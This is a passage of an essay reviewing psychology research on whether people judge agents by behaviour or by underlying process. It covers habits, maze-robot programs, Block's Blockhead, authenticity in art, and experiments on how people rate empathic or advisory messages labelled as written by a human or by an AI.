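Inverse planning assumes that the agent acted on a plan. Ullman and Bass point out that people often act automatically, and they compare the difference between automatic and planned action to mental arithmetic. Most people answer 5 × 7 at once, as if from a lookup table, but have to work out 51 × 71 step by step. A customer who hears "Do you want milk with that?" probably assumes that baristas ask everybody, and does not wonder what this one believes or desires.

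In the first of their two studies, Ullman and Bass asked 2,962 people to recall their interactions over the past week and estimate how often the other person had seemed to be acting automatically. The average was 44.5%, but few people were close to it. Answers clustered around 30% and 70%, and nothing Ullman and Bass recorded, including age, education and profession, explained which cluster a person fell into. (The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 44.7% to 46.3%, which does not contain the average, so one of the figures is presumably a misprint.)

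About 1,500 participants added an example. More than a third of the examples came from customer service, but people also described friends, parents and spouses. One woman said her husband had a script for seeming to pay attention while he looked at his phone. She presumably objected because his responses, though appropriate, didn't come from listening to her.

The second study tested whether people agree about who is acting automatically. Ullman and Bass collected 90 short clips from YouTube, including advertisements, cooking videos, news and acting. Each of 1,566 people watched 30 clips and rated the speakers from 0 to 100 on one of five qualities: how automatic, informative, engaging, convincing or likable they were. People rating automaticity answered an average of 5.63 seconds after each clip ended, about as fast as those rating the other qualities.

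Ullman and Bass measured agreement by repeatedly splitting the raters into two random halves and correlating the halves' average ratings of each clip. For automaticity the correlation was .94, which shows that large groups rank the clips consistently, but two individual raters often disagree. Each half contained about 50 people per clip, and averaging over that many people removes most of their individual disagreements. Under standard assumptions, a correlation of .94 between groups of that size implies a correlation of only about .23 between two individuals.

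Observers who notice a script do not necessarily think less of the person following it. Clips with more automatic speakers were not reliably less likable, engaging or convincing, and they were somewhat more informative. Ullman and Bass note that people expect a script in many situations. For example, a cashier who asks how you are would be surprised to hear about your sick cat.

Teaching seems to be different. Ullman and Bass summarise *Teaching without thinking*, a 2024 paper they wrote with two colleagues, in which people distinguished teachers who taught by rote from those who did not and rated the rote teachers lower on several measures of teaching. A teacher who is only reciting will probably struggle with a question the script does not cover, and Ullman and Bass suggest that listeners may stop paying attention to someone who seems to have pressed "play" on a recording. The ratings could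 therefore reflect a dislike of rote teaching itself or an expectation that it works less well.

### Habits, blame and effort

A person can also follow a habit when it no longer serves her goals. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) describe a habit as a lookup table in which an agent stores how rewarding each action has been. Looking up an action takes little effort, but the table goes out of date. In one experiment they cite, rats learned to press a lever for food, and a researcher then made the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing the lever, but those with extensive training carried on because pressing it had never led to a bad result.

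Gershman and colleagues tested whether people expect this of one another. Participants read about a man starting a new job who has been told that his office door gets stuck if he turns the knob anticlockwise. His doorknobs at home either all turn clockwise or all turn anticlockwise. Participants rated which way he would turn the office knob, from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). They gave a rating of 83 if he turned knobs clockwise at home and 41 if he turned them anticlockwise, so they expected habit to override what he knew.

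Other participants learned that he had turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague in the office for the day. They rated his blame at 69 out of 100 if he was used to turning knobs clockwise and 48 if he was used to turning them anticlockwise. This comes closer to testing intuitive behaviourism than the mouse experiments do, because the man's action at the office and its result are the same in both versions. Participants apparently judged him differently because they inferred different causes. In a further group of 41 people, 32 attributed the mistake to habit when he was used to turning knobs anticlockwise, and 27 called it an accident when he was used to turning them clockwise.

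A behaviourist could reply that the man's history with doorknobs is also behaviour, which other people could have seen. But participants were not blaming him for that history, and it seems to matter because of what it implies about how he came to turn the knob. The result also shows that people do not always judge lookup-like behaviour harshly, since habit partly excuses the man for trapping his colleague, even though it counts against a teacher.

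Two further experiments changed the man's state of mind. When he was used to turning knobs anticlockwise, participants rated his likely choice at 33 if he hurried and acted at once, and at 64 if he hesitated first. They also thought he was more likely to make the mistake if he was preoccupied with a meeting. Being preoccupied reduced his blame rating from 49 to 39, but his speed made no significant difference. Gershman and colleagues suggest that once people learn he turned the knob the wrong way, they conclude he acted from habit, whether or not he hesitated.

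People may use the fact that thinking takes effort to infer what is going on in someone's head. Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation*, propose that observers expect others to achieve their goals with as little thinking as possible. Suppose a woman solves a difficult puzzle instantly. An observer with this expectation will suspect that she remembers the answer, because nobody could have worked it out so fast. If she takes a minute over an easy puzzle, the observer will suspect that her mind was elsewhere, because the puzzle did not need that much thought. *Thinking about thinking through inverse reasoning* extends the approach to situations in which people do little that others can observe. Both papers are about how people infer a mental process, so they leave open whether people would rate the woman who remembered the answer above or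 below someone who took longer and worked it out.

### Cues and accuracy

These studies suggest that observers use an agent's speed, its history and how distracted it seems. The work on rote teaching adds repetition, inattention to the listener and the absence of "um" and "er". None of these cues is conclusive. Gershman and colleagues found that people connect quick actions with habit, but also cite research in which people took a quick decision as a sign of confidence. Ullman and Bass observe that a trained actor can rehearse hesitations, and that someone may deliberately behave like a robot.

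Much less is known about whether people's inferences are right. Ullman and Bass did not establish which speakers in their clips were following a script, so their study measures agreement, not accuracy. The acting clips offer a hint, because actors normally speak lines they have learned. On average, participants' ratings of how automatic the speakers seemed put these clips in the middle group, below advertisements and above video diaries. Perhaps the actors had hidden the script, or perhaps participants were judging the characters instead. Advertisements may have scored highly because people know that advertisers write scripts, however the speaker sounds.

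People may also infer habits too rarely. In another of Gershman and colleagues' experiments, participants watched a man take the same route home either twice or eight times before a shortcut opened. Most expected him to use the shortcut, including 86% of those who had seen him take the old route eight times. Yet Gershman and colleagues cite research in which most people who had repeated a route through a virtual maze nine times overlooked half of the shortcuts that later opened. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but participants seem to have expected more planning than people do.

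People may not think of habit unless someone reminds them. Gershman and colleagues asked 51 people how likely a commuter was to ignore a shortcut and keep to his usual route after commuting for 5 to 100 days, and explained that he might have formed a habit. Participants thought he was more likely to do so the longer he had commuted. When another 33 people answered the same question without any mention of habit, the number of days made no reliable difference. The doorknob story doesn't mention habit either, but the details about the man's doors at home have no obvious purpose except to suggest one. In everyday life, where nobody selects the relevant details, people might attribute habits less often than in these experiments.

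### What the mixed position predicts

Researchers could test the mixed position by showing participants lucky and unlucky planners and asking half the participants to remember a seven-digit number while they watch. If people judge only by outcomes, the extra task should not change the advantage they give to lucky planners. If people always judge by plans, lucky planners should have no advantage in either group. If the mixed position is right, the advantage should be larger among participants who are remembering the number, because they have less attention left for working out what a good planner would do.

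The opposite change should follow if observers are given the calculations. Suppose each film displayed the chance that the treat was in each room and the average length of a search that began there. According to the mixed position, people who usually judge by the outcome should now pay more attention to the mouse's choice, and weak planners should change the most. If they still preferred lucky mice, they would more likely have understood the plans and had a different idea of intelligence.

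The position also predicts that preferences between programs will be strongest where people can most easily see how the programs differ. Bigelow and Ullman did not find this pattern when they compared their two groups' answers pair by pair, though their experiment could have missed it. To test this directly, researchers could ask the same people which program is better and then which one would solve more mazes. If the mixed position is right, those who can identify the more general program should be more likely to have preferred it.

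## Do people value the process itself or what it predicts?

Bigelow and Ullman's participants may have valued the robots' code only as evidence of how the robots would behave. Someone buying a used car may likewise inspect the engine, without caring about engines, because it is the best evidence of how long the car will run. The turner solves mazes in which the shuttler drives back and forth forever, so a behaviourist who counts potential behaviour has good reason to prefer the turner.

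Bigelow and Ullman treat Generalization as a cognitive measure in their experiments because participants saw the two robots behave alike and only the code differed. This is a good argument that participants used the code, but they may have used it only to predict behaviour. To show that people value the process itself, an experiment would have to find that they still prefer one program when they are sure both agents will always behave the same way.

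### What differs in each comparison

| Comparison | Actual behaviour | Potential behaviour | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Efficiency pairs | Differs (one robot is faster) | Solve nearly the same share of mazes | Differs |
| Representation Efficiency pairs | Same | Solve nearly the same share of mazes | Differs |
| Generalization pairs | Same | Differs | Differs |
| Blockhead and an intelligent speaker | Same | Same | Differs |

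Block's psychologism concerns systems that match in both actual and potential behaviour. The programs in the Generalization pairs don't, so a preference between them is no evidence that people agree with him. The Representation Efficiency pairs come closest to his case, but two programs could solve the same share of mazes and still succeed in different ones. For example, one might cope only with right bends and the other only with left bends.

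Two programs that solve exactly the same mazes can also differ in speed. Suppose someone adds a pointless check to the turner:

```
Turner:         repeat [ if path forward { move forward }
                         else { turn right, move forward } ]

Padded turner:  repeat [ if path forward { move forward }
                         else { if path forward { turn left }
                                else { turn right, move forward } } ]
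```

The two robots do the same thing in a straight passage. At a bend, the padded turner finds a wall ahead, checks again for an opening, and then turns right. It never runs the "turn left" command, but it wastes one action at every bend. A participant who noticed this could prefer the shorter program because it would be faster in other mazes. That would again be a preference about behaviour.

Someone might likewise prefer the intelligent speaker to Blockhead because Blockhead runs out of conversation after an hour. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years. He also imagines a version of the machine that never runs out, because its programmers keep adding to the stored conversations while it runs. The programmers never see the judge's remarks, so the machine is still the one responding. Anyone who still prefers the intelligent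 speaker to this version must have some other reason.

### Shorter, but not expected to solve more

In the Representation Efficiency pairs of Experiment 2, people chose the shorter program 66% of the time when asked which was "better", but only 44% of the time when asked which "solves more mazes". Different people answered the two questions, but the two groups had no obvious reason to hold different beliefs about the programs.

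Suppose they held the same beliefs. If people called a program better whenever they expected it to solve more mazes, the shorter program would have received 44 of every 100 votes for "better". It received 66, so at least 22 of those votes must have come from people who, if asked, would have picked the longer program as the one that solves more mazes. The number could be as high as 56, if everyone who would have picked the longer program still thought the shorter one better.

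(Bigelow and Ullman write at one point that all the results for "solves more mazes" were above 50%. This is presumably a slip, because their table gives 44% and they go on to discuss people's tendency to expect more of longer programs.)

Some participants must have guessed which program solved more mazes, but this doesn't support the behavioural explanation, because someone who has no idea which program solves more mazes can't use that to decide which is better. A behaviourist could instead suggest that the question people were asked influenced their judgments. Perhaps participants asked about other mazes reasoned that more code must do more, while those asked for the better program had a vague sense that short programs are more versatile. This is possible, but the data contain no evidence for it.

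Bigelow and Ullman suggest that simplicity may be a cue to generality, as it is with the short but versatile wall follower. The 44% fits badly with the idea that participants believed this about these pairs. But people could still have come to like short programs through long experience of simple methods that work in many places.

The question about mazes also covered only one kind of prediction. A participant could expect the longer program to solve more mazes and still prefer the shorter one because it seemed likely to run faster, break down less often or be easier to repair. So the results don't rule out every explanation based on future behaviour.

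### Other reasons to prefer a short program

Participants may have chosen the shorter program because they found it easier to understand. Bigelow and Ullman note that a longer program takes more time and effort to simulate mentally, and the median participant in Experiment 2 spent 25 minutes on the task. If difficulty were the main reason, people who had never programmed would probably have preferred short code more strongly, but the results for programmers and non-programmers were similar. This is only weak evidence against this explanation, because the programs were small enough for nearly everyone to follow. In Experiment 2, non-programmers answered 94% of the practice questions correctly and programmers 99%.

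People could prefer code that is easy to understand for more than one reason. A robot's owner might want to understand its program so that she can predict when it will fail, which is a concern about behaviour. Or she might simply enjoy being able to see how the program works.

A dislike of redundant code is a more promising explanation because it could also account for the weaker preference in the randomly generated pairs. Under Bigelow and Ullman's definition, someone who rates a program lower for having useless commands is an intuitive cognitivist, provided she doesn't expect the commands to affect performance. But she need not agree with Block, who would have no reason to call one machine intelligent and not the other if both used the same sensible method and one had a few unnecessary instructions.

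Blockhead is hard to judge by program length because its lookup routine is very short but its table is astronomically long. Someone who likes short programs will think badly of Blockhead only if she counts the table as part of the program. Block objects that the processing is too simple, so he could dislike the lookup routine while she likes it.

The preference might also be a learned taste, and not only among programmers. A child, for example, might learn to like short instructions because they usually work, and still like them when length makes no difference. A behaviourist would then be right about how the child acquired the preference, but the child would now value short instructions for their own sake.

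### Effort as a clue to quality

Researchers have also studied cases outside the maze in which people judge the same product but learn different things about its history. In 2004, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues proposed that people treat the effort behind a product as a sign of its quality, which they called the effort heuristic. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, a 2026 paper on AI-generated art, cites the heuristic to support the claim that people's judgements of value depend on how they think a product was made as well as on its surface features.

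People who rate a work higher because more effort went into it may still care only about the product. Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, explain that people use effort to judge quality when quality is hard to assess, as with the price of a painting or the scientific contribution of a book. Effort is usually a reliable clue, because works tend to be better when their makers spend longer on them. Someone who rates a painting higher after hearing that it took months may therefore think it has merits she hasn't noticed.

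The evidence for the effort heuristic is mixed. According to FORRT's replication atlas entry *The effort heuristic*, Ziano and colleagues (2023) repeated two of the original experiments and found support for the second but not the first. A revised attempt at the first gave mixed results.

People seem to draw different conclusions from effort depending on what they think art requires. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, prompted participants to think either that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. A subtler version varied whether participants first judged the work's quality or the artist's talent. Participants inferred high quality from great effort only when they had in mind the idea that good art takes effort. We would expect this if people treat effort as a clue to quality, since what a clue indicates depends on what else they believe. It is harder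 to explain if they simply admire hard work.

### Originals and perfect copies

Perfect copies make a better test because an object's history can't reveal a hidden difference in quality between them and the original. Newman and Bloom (2012), in *Art and authenticity*, asked why people value original artworks more than identical duplicates. In five experiments, participants read hypothetical stories in which someone duplicated an original object. The object might be a painting or a piece of furniture, and the stories also varied in how the original and the duplicate came about. In one story, an artist sees another artist's landscape and decides to paint a very similar one.

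Newman and Bloom's results support two explanations. One is that people value the original as a unique creative act, which Newman and Bloom call a performance. The other is contagion, the idea that an object gains something from physical contact with the artist. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, a copy falls short in both respects, however closely it resembles the original.

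Only the first explanation resembles a judgement about a program. The second artist had to paint the landscape but did not have to think of it, much as Blockhead delivers a pun that somebody else invented. Contagion is different, because an artist could touch a canvas without doing anything clever to it. People may also value originals because they are unique. *The Vanity of Small Differences* separates uniqueness from contagion and notes that an ordinary preference for originals could rest on either. A collector might also pay more for an original only because she expects other collectors to.

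Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* describes a study by Newman, Bartels and Smith in which 37 undergraduates read about a student who made an artwork or a tool. He or someone else then made an exact duplicate, and the original was destroyed. Participants were less willing to treat a duplicate artwork than a duplicate tool as a continuation of the original. They were more willing to treat a duplicate artwork that way if the same student had made it. These findings suggest that history can matter even when two products are the same, but they may not apply to robots.

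The sample was small, and the question was about identity rather than quality. Still, a maze robot is more like a hammer than a painting, and people may care only whether a hammer works, even if they care a great deal about who painted a landscape.

Philosophers of art disagree about whether a work's history should matter, much as philosophers of mind disagree about Blockhead. In *Artistic Crimes*, Dutton argues against the many people who think authenticity is irrelevant to aesthetic merit. He says everyone accepts that forgery affects a work's price and raises moral and historical questions. One of his examples is Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter who felt that critics had failed to recognise his genius and planned to take revenge by forging a Vermeer.

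### Watching a machine create

Judgements of creativity may depend on the process even more than judgements of beauty do. *How Does Embodiment Affect the Human Perception of Computational Creativity?* (2022) proposes studying creativity judgements by showing one observer only the finished work, letting a second also watch it take shape, and letting a third watch the machine making it.

In *From Product to Producer* (2025), Pennanen, Linkola and colleagues used this approach with two drawing robots (a plotter and a robot arm). They tested and selected their materials with 30 people and ran the main experiment with another 60. Participants rated the drawings as more creative when they could watch the lines appear on the page, and more creative still when they could also see the robot. Ratings did not differ significantly between the two robots.

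A behaviourist could accept this result, because the lines appearing on the page are visible behaviour. Participants didn't see the robots' programs and were led to believe they were watching a creative AI system. The order of events could also have contributed. According to Aalto University's *Is AI truly creative?*, participants saw the robot in the final stage, when they may have been more familiar with the drawings or have guessed what the researchers expected.

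Pennanen and colleagues mention portrait-painting software that displays a human hand making the movements of painting. If a display like this raises ratings, viewers are responding to an apparent process that has little to do with how the program actually works. They might care how the program works but misunderstand it, or they might just enjoy watching the hand.

Bianchi and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people who watched robots draw portraits gave the portraits higher aesthetic ratings than people who were only told that a robot had made them or were told nothing about how they were made. But the people who watched could also sit for their own portrait, so the pleasure of taking part may explain some of the difference.

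### Effort in art and economy in mazes

People sometimes reward effort in art, but in the maze experiments they preferred the faster robot and the shorter program. These preferences are compatible because effort, speed and program length are different things. A programmer might spend a week reducing a long program to five blocks, and someone could admire both her effort and the short program.

Effort is also less useful as a clue in a maze, because participants could see whether each robot reached the goal and how long it took, whereas viewers of a painting may not know how good it is. Participants had to guess only about mazes they had not seen, and for those they leaned towards the longer program, as if it were more capable. Bigelow and Ullman connect this with research on "complexity bias", a tendency to favour more complicated options. This preference resembles the effort heuristic in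 that people took a larger input as a sign of a better output.

People may also expect different things of artists and machines. In one study that Bianchi and colleagues review, participants gave higher liking and beauty ratings to artworks that seemed to have taken great effort when they believed a person had made them, and to artworks that seemed to have taken low to moderate effort when they believed AI had. But in another study in the same review, participants rated AI work as more creative when they heard that it had taken more effort. Perhaps people want a machine to use little effort when it performs a task and more when it makes art, but these two studies aren't enough to establish that.

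### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could start with two programs that behave identically in every maze. This is easy to arrange by writing out the turner's instructions twice:

```
Short turner:  repeat [ if path forward { move forward }
                        else { turn right, move forward } ]

Long turner:   repeat [ if path forward { move forward }
                        else { turn right, move forward }
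                        if path forward { move forward }
                        else { turn right, move forward } ]
```

The short turner has five blocks and the long turner has nine. If both stop on reaching the goal, they take the same actions in the same order wherever they are placed. The researchers would tell half of the participants this and tell the others nothing. All participants could answer "equally good".

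If people prefer short programs because they expect them to perform better elsewhere, the preference should mostly disappear among those who know that the programs always behave alike. Some participants may not believe this, so the researchers should also ask them to bet part of their payment on which robot would finish a new maze first, with a tie as an option. Someone who bets on a tie but still calls the robot with the short program better cannot be basing that judgment on a difference in performance.

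To test whether ease of understanding explains the preference, the researchers could give some participants a one-sentence description of both programs: move forward if you can, and otherwise turn right and then move forward. These participants could also practise until they predicted either robot's next move equally quickly. If the preference became much weaker, difficulty would explain a good part of it. If not, a dislike of redundancy or a learned taste for short instructions would be more likely. Comparing people who had learned to program with people who had not would help identify a taste that comes from training, but not one that everybody picks up.

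None of this would test Block's claim, because the short and long turners use the same method. To test it, the researchers could choose twelve mazes and tell participants that the robots will never enter any others. One robot would run the wall follower, checking for openings as it went. The other would have a list of the wall follower's moves in each maze and would replay the list for the maze it was in, pausing wherever the wall follower would stop to check. Like the adder and the million-entry table, the two robots would behave identically in every situation where they could be used.

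The list would be much longer than the wall follower, so people might dislike it only for its length. The researchers could make the programs equally long by repeating the wall follower's instructions until both had the same number of blocks. Any dislike of redundancy would then count against the wall follower. Another group should watch the films without seeing any code, to confirm that people find the robots equally good when they know only what the robots do.

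If people who bet on a tie still preferred the wall follower, that would be much better evidence for intuitive cognitivism than the preference for the turner over the shuttler. The researchers should also ask some participants which robot is better and others which is more intelligent. Someone who needs a robot for only those twelve mazes has no practical reason to prefer the wall follower, but she may still think that it finds its way while the other robot has merely been given directions.

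## How people judge AI systems that give the same output

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice can't see its program but usually knows that a machine is answering. Researchers can therefore run a rough version of Bigelow and Ullman's comparison without teaching anyone to read code. They show the same kind of message to two groups, tell one group that a person wrote it and the other that an AI did, and ask both to rate it. An intuitive behaviourist would ignore the label and judge the message by its words.

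### The same message from a person or an AI

Most of these experiments concern emotional support. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked participants to describe a difficult situation, then sent them a reply written by either another person or Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat. Each reply was labelled as coming from a person or a chatbot, sometimes falsely. The chatbot's replies made participants feel more heard than the human replies did, but participants felt less heard when they believed a chatbot had replied. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes what appears to be the same study, and adds that people felt equally heard by both when the labels were accurate, so the chatbot's better wording had roughly made up for the effect of its label.

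In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) had an AI write every reply and varied only whether it was labelled as human or AI. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them.

Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first of these studies as a class project, and gives the size of the original effect as *d* = 0.34. Participants described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute and read a reply. In the replication, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the replies. The 272 people in the analysis gave an average of 9.2 out of 10 for empathy if they thought another participant had replied and 8.5 if they thought an AI had (*d* = 0.47). (These averages come from Zhao's statistical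 output. The accompanying text gives slightly different ones.)

The two groups read different replies, because the model responded to each participant's own story. But it generated the replies in the same way for both groups, so differences in quality should have averaged out.

The AI label can also lower ratings of more practical advice. In Reis, Reis and Kunde's *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled "human", "AI" or "human + AI". They found the "human" advice more empathic than the "AI" advice (*d* = 0.27) and more reliable (*d* = 0.28), but no easier to understand.

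In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found a smaller effect. Their participants read advice to a friend facing a possible break-up. People wrote half of the texts and GPT-4 wrote the other half, but the author labels did not depend on who had actually written them. Participants rated each text from 1 to 5 for quality and for three kinds of empathy: recognising the friend's feelings (cognitive), sharing them (emotional) and wanting to help (motivational).

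In Experiment 1, with 641 people, the label had no significant effect on any of these ratings. Almost a third of the original participants had failed to recall their instructions, so in Experiment 2 the researchers repeated the label on every page beside an icon of a person or a robot. This time the 500 participants rated the advice higher under the human label than under the AI label, both for quality (an average of 3.91 compared with 3.60) and for emotional empathy.

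| Experiment | What people rated | Advantage of the human label (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Empathy of a reply to the participant | 0.34 |
| Zhao | Empathy of a reply to the participant | 0.47 |
| Reis and colleagues, first study | Empathy of medical advice | 0.27 |
| Reis and colleagues, first study | Reliability of medical advice | 0.28 |
| Reis and colleagues, first study | Ease of understanding | Not significant |
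| Festor and colleagues, Experiment 1 | Quality and three kinds of empathy | Not significant |
| Festor and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Quality of relationship advice | 0.26 |
| Festor and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Emotional empathy of relationship advice | 0.21 |

Festor and colleagues conclude that evidence of a bias against AI labels is limited, but that conclusion depends heavily on their strict threshold for significance. They counted a difference only if chance would produce one that large less than 1% of the time. At the usual 5% threshold, the label would have had a significant effect on all four ratings in Experiment 2. Even in Experiment 1, every rating was lower on average under the AI label than under the human label, whether GPT-4 or a person had written the advice.

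They have better support for their other conclusion, that readers respond mainly to the language. Readers rated GPT-4's advice higher in quality than the human advice in both experiments (*d* = 0.41 and 0.53), a larger difference than the label made. In Experiment 1, readers who knew they were reading GPT-4's advice rated it 3.91, while those who knew they were reading human advice rated it 3.64. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 19 effects that found a similar advantage for AI-written replies, of 0.54 standard deviations.

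The label may have mattered more to Rubin and Zhao's participants because they had described their own experiences and were waiting for someone to respond, whereas Festor's participants were reading advice for an imaginary friend. Festor and colleagues also suggest that people may be getting used to AI-written text. That fits poorly with the effect Zhao found in late 2025, although the sample was small.

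People in these experiments also rated messages, not agents, and the two judgements can differ. According to *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong et al., 2026), people still prefer human empathy even though they sometimes rate the AI's more highly. For example, a person could admire a chatbot's letter of condolence and still want one from her sister.

### What else the label changes

Readers who see an "AI" label learn that the author has a different program from a person's, but they also learn many other things, such as that nobody spent time writing the reply or will later ask how things turned out.

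The label can even affect whether a message is true. "I know how much that hurts" may be an honest report when a person writes it, but most readers would presumably doubt it if they thought it came from a chatbot. Festor and colleagues measured emotional empathy by asking whether the author seemed to experience similar emotions or situations. Someone who gave a lower rating under the AI label may simply have been answering this question literally. (Even so, advice with the AI label averaged 3.08 out of 5, so many readers evidently went by how it sounded.)

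Sincerity would also explain why the label lowered ratings of some replies more than others. Rubin and colleagues found that the label's effect came mainly from replies that emphasised emotional sharing and care. In Zhao's replication, the label significantly changed ratings of these two qualities but not of how well the reply showed understanding. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) point out that people see AI as unable to truly feel, care or be emotionally invested in a relationship, and that these are the qualities that make social support effective. A chatbot could use a very sophisticated process to work out that someone is sad and still lack all of these qualities.

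Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, offers another explanation in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026). She proposes that empathy from a person changes what the recipient expects about closeness and future commitment, and that the effect is weaker when the empathy takes little effort or is automated. A friend who listens tonight, for example, may also help you move house on Saturday. If this is why people prefer human replies, they are judging the potential behaviour of whoever wrote the reply, and an intuitive behaviourist who counts potential behaviour can accept the result.

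Effort may matter too. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) summarises experiments in which how much effort people thought a human had made strongly predicted empathy, trust and support. This could explain why Rubin and colleagues' participants also thought less of "human" replies when they suspected that an AI had helped. They still believed that a person had replied, but may have thought that the person had not tried very hard. Zhao found a tendency in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance.

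For medical advice, people may have used the label as a clue to quality. Readers can judge for themselves whether advice is clear, but most cannot check whether it is medically sound, and the label affected ratings of reliability but not of clarity. However, Reis and colleagues found that people rated "human + AI" advice no higher than "AI" advice for either reliability or empathy. If people had thought that a human would catch the AI's mistakes, the combination should have seemed more reliable. Perhaps they imagined that the AI had written the advice and the human had merely approved it.

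Beliefs about how news was produced also seem to affect how people judge it. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made people think headlines were less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether people or AI had written them. Altay and Gilardi attribute this to people assuming that AI had done the whole job. That assumption is at least a belief about the process, but readers had a practical reason to care about it, since a headline that no editor has checked is more likely to be wrong.

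The label experiments count against the strictest form of intuitive behaviourism, because people's ratings did not depend only on the words. They are much weaker evidence for intuitive cognitivism, because people would probably value a letter from a friend more than the same letter from a stranger, even though both writers have human minds.

### Describing the mechanism or showing the reasoning

A better test would be to tell everyone that an AI had written the message and vary only the account of how the AI works. Researchers could tell one group that a chatbot had retrieved its advice from a store of ready-made replies, and other groups that it had predicted the advice word by word or had reasoned about the problem. Nobody would expect a human friend, so sincerity and commitment should make less difference. If people are intuitive cognitivists about chatbots, they should presumably think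 less of the one that looks up its replies, as Block does of Blockhead.

Even these descriptions would tell people more than how the program works. Some participants might prefer the retrieved advice because a human may have written it. Others might prefer the system that reasons because they expect it to answer their next question better. Having participants bet on how well each system would answer new questions, as proposed for the maze robots, would deal with the second problem.

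Experiments that show people a chatbot's reasoning are harder to interpret. Suppose a chatbot recommends the 8.15 train. One group sees only this answer, while another also sees the chatbot compare the departures and allow time for a change of platform. The second group has more output, which it can use to check the answer. If these people think better of the chatbot, they may be judging it by its better output.

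To keep the output the same, the researchers should show both groups the comparison of departures. They could tell one group that the chatbot used the comparison to reach its answer, and the other that the chatbot picked its answer first and wrote the comparison afterwards. An intuitive cognitivist would have a reason to prefer the first chatbot. A behaviourist who expected that chatbot to choose better trains in future would too, so the researchers would again need to ask people what they expected.

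People also hold different beliefs about the same AI system before anyone explains it to them. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) measured some of these beliefs and compared them with how people used the system's advice. In summer 2024, 410 American adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own. The advice really came from people who had done the task earlier, and it was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as participants' own first answers.

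When ChatGPT's advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time, but switching did not make them significantly more accurate. Participants who thought ChatGPT more intelligent accepted much more of its advice, while those who thought it more capable of emotions and other experiences accepted slightly less.

So people treated the same kind of advice differently depending on what sort of mind they imagined behind it. But thinking ChatGPT is intelligent partly means expecting it to get questions right, which is a reason to take its advice even for someone who doesn't care how it works. The results are also only correlations. People who like new technology, for example, might both call ChatGPT intelligent and follow its advice.

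### The same act by a person or a robot

Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, compared how people explain the same act when a person or a robot performs it. They showed 90 university students in Sweden pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen. 47 students saw Ellis as a woman, and the other 43 saw Ellis as a humanoid robot. Ellis did eight things, including mopping the floor, making a fantastic cake, breaking a glass and lying about having cooked the dinner. The students rated from 1 to 7 how intentional, controllable and desirable each act was, and how plausible they found seven kinds of explanation for it, such as a conscious goal or a personality trait.

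Participants thought the woman's and the robot's behaviour about equally intentional, with average ratings of 4.14 and 4.16, but thought the woman had somewhat more control over what she did (*d* = 0.26). Their ratings of the explanations were also similar in about four out of five cases.

The average intentionality ratings for the woman and the robot were equal overall, but differed when good and bad behaviour were considered separately. Participants rated the positive acts and events as more intentional for the woman (5.40) than for the robot (5.00). Thellman and colleagues write in their results section that participants rated three of the four negative ones as less intentional for the robot, but in their discussion they write that participants rated them as more intentional. The discussion is probably right, because half of the ratings concerned negative behaviour, and the overall averages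 therefore imply negative averages of about 2.9 for the woman and 3.3 for the robot. Participants also found a conscious goal a more plausible explanation when the robot burned the cake or broke the glass than when the woman did.

Participants may have reasoned that a woman who breaks a glass has had an accident, whereas a robot does what someone programmed it to do. This might also explain why they thought the robot had much less control over lying (*d* = 0.84) and over being happy (*d* = 0.76), two results that Thellman and colleagues do not explain. If so, participants' beliefs about the program affected how they interpreted an act, even though they did not know what the program was.

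The experiment's wording may have hidden other differences. The sentence "Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner" already implies that Ellis knows the truth and wants to mislead someone. Participants who accepted it could hardly avoid treating the robot as having intentions. They may also have been playing along. Thellman and colleagues note that someone watching a cartoon can see that Donald Duck is angry without believing that he exists.

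Psychologists at Vanderbilt University avoid such words by asking for predictions. Their *Concepts About Agency* page describes showing participants a picture of a toy duck and another object, and asking them to imagine that a person, a computer or a robot has acted on the duck. The two objects then swap places. Participants who think the agent wanted the duck should expect it to go for the duck again, while those who think it was repeating a movement should expect it to go to the place where the duck was.

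Participants expected people to pursue the object much more often than they expected computers to. They treated robots, even human-looking ones, like computers until the researchers drew their attention to a series of choices a robot had made. *The interrelationship between concepts about agency and students' use of teachable-agent learning* (Jaeger, Hymel and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants still distinguish between humans and machines when they imagine machines of the distant future. Neither the limits of present technology nor how intelligent the machines seem fully explains the difference.

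The agent behaves the same way in each version of this task, so participants must be using their beliefs about people and machines. But they use those beliefs to predict what the agent might do, and nobody asks them which agent is better.

### Whether people think AI systems are conscious

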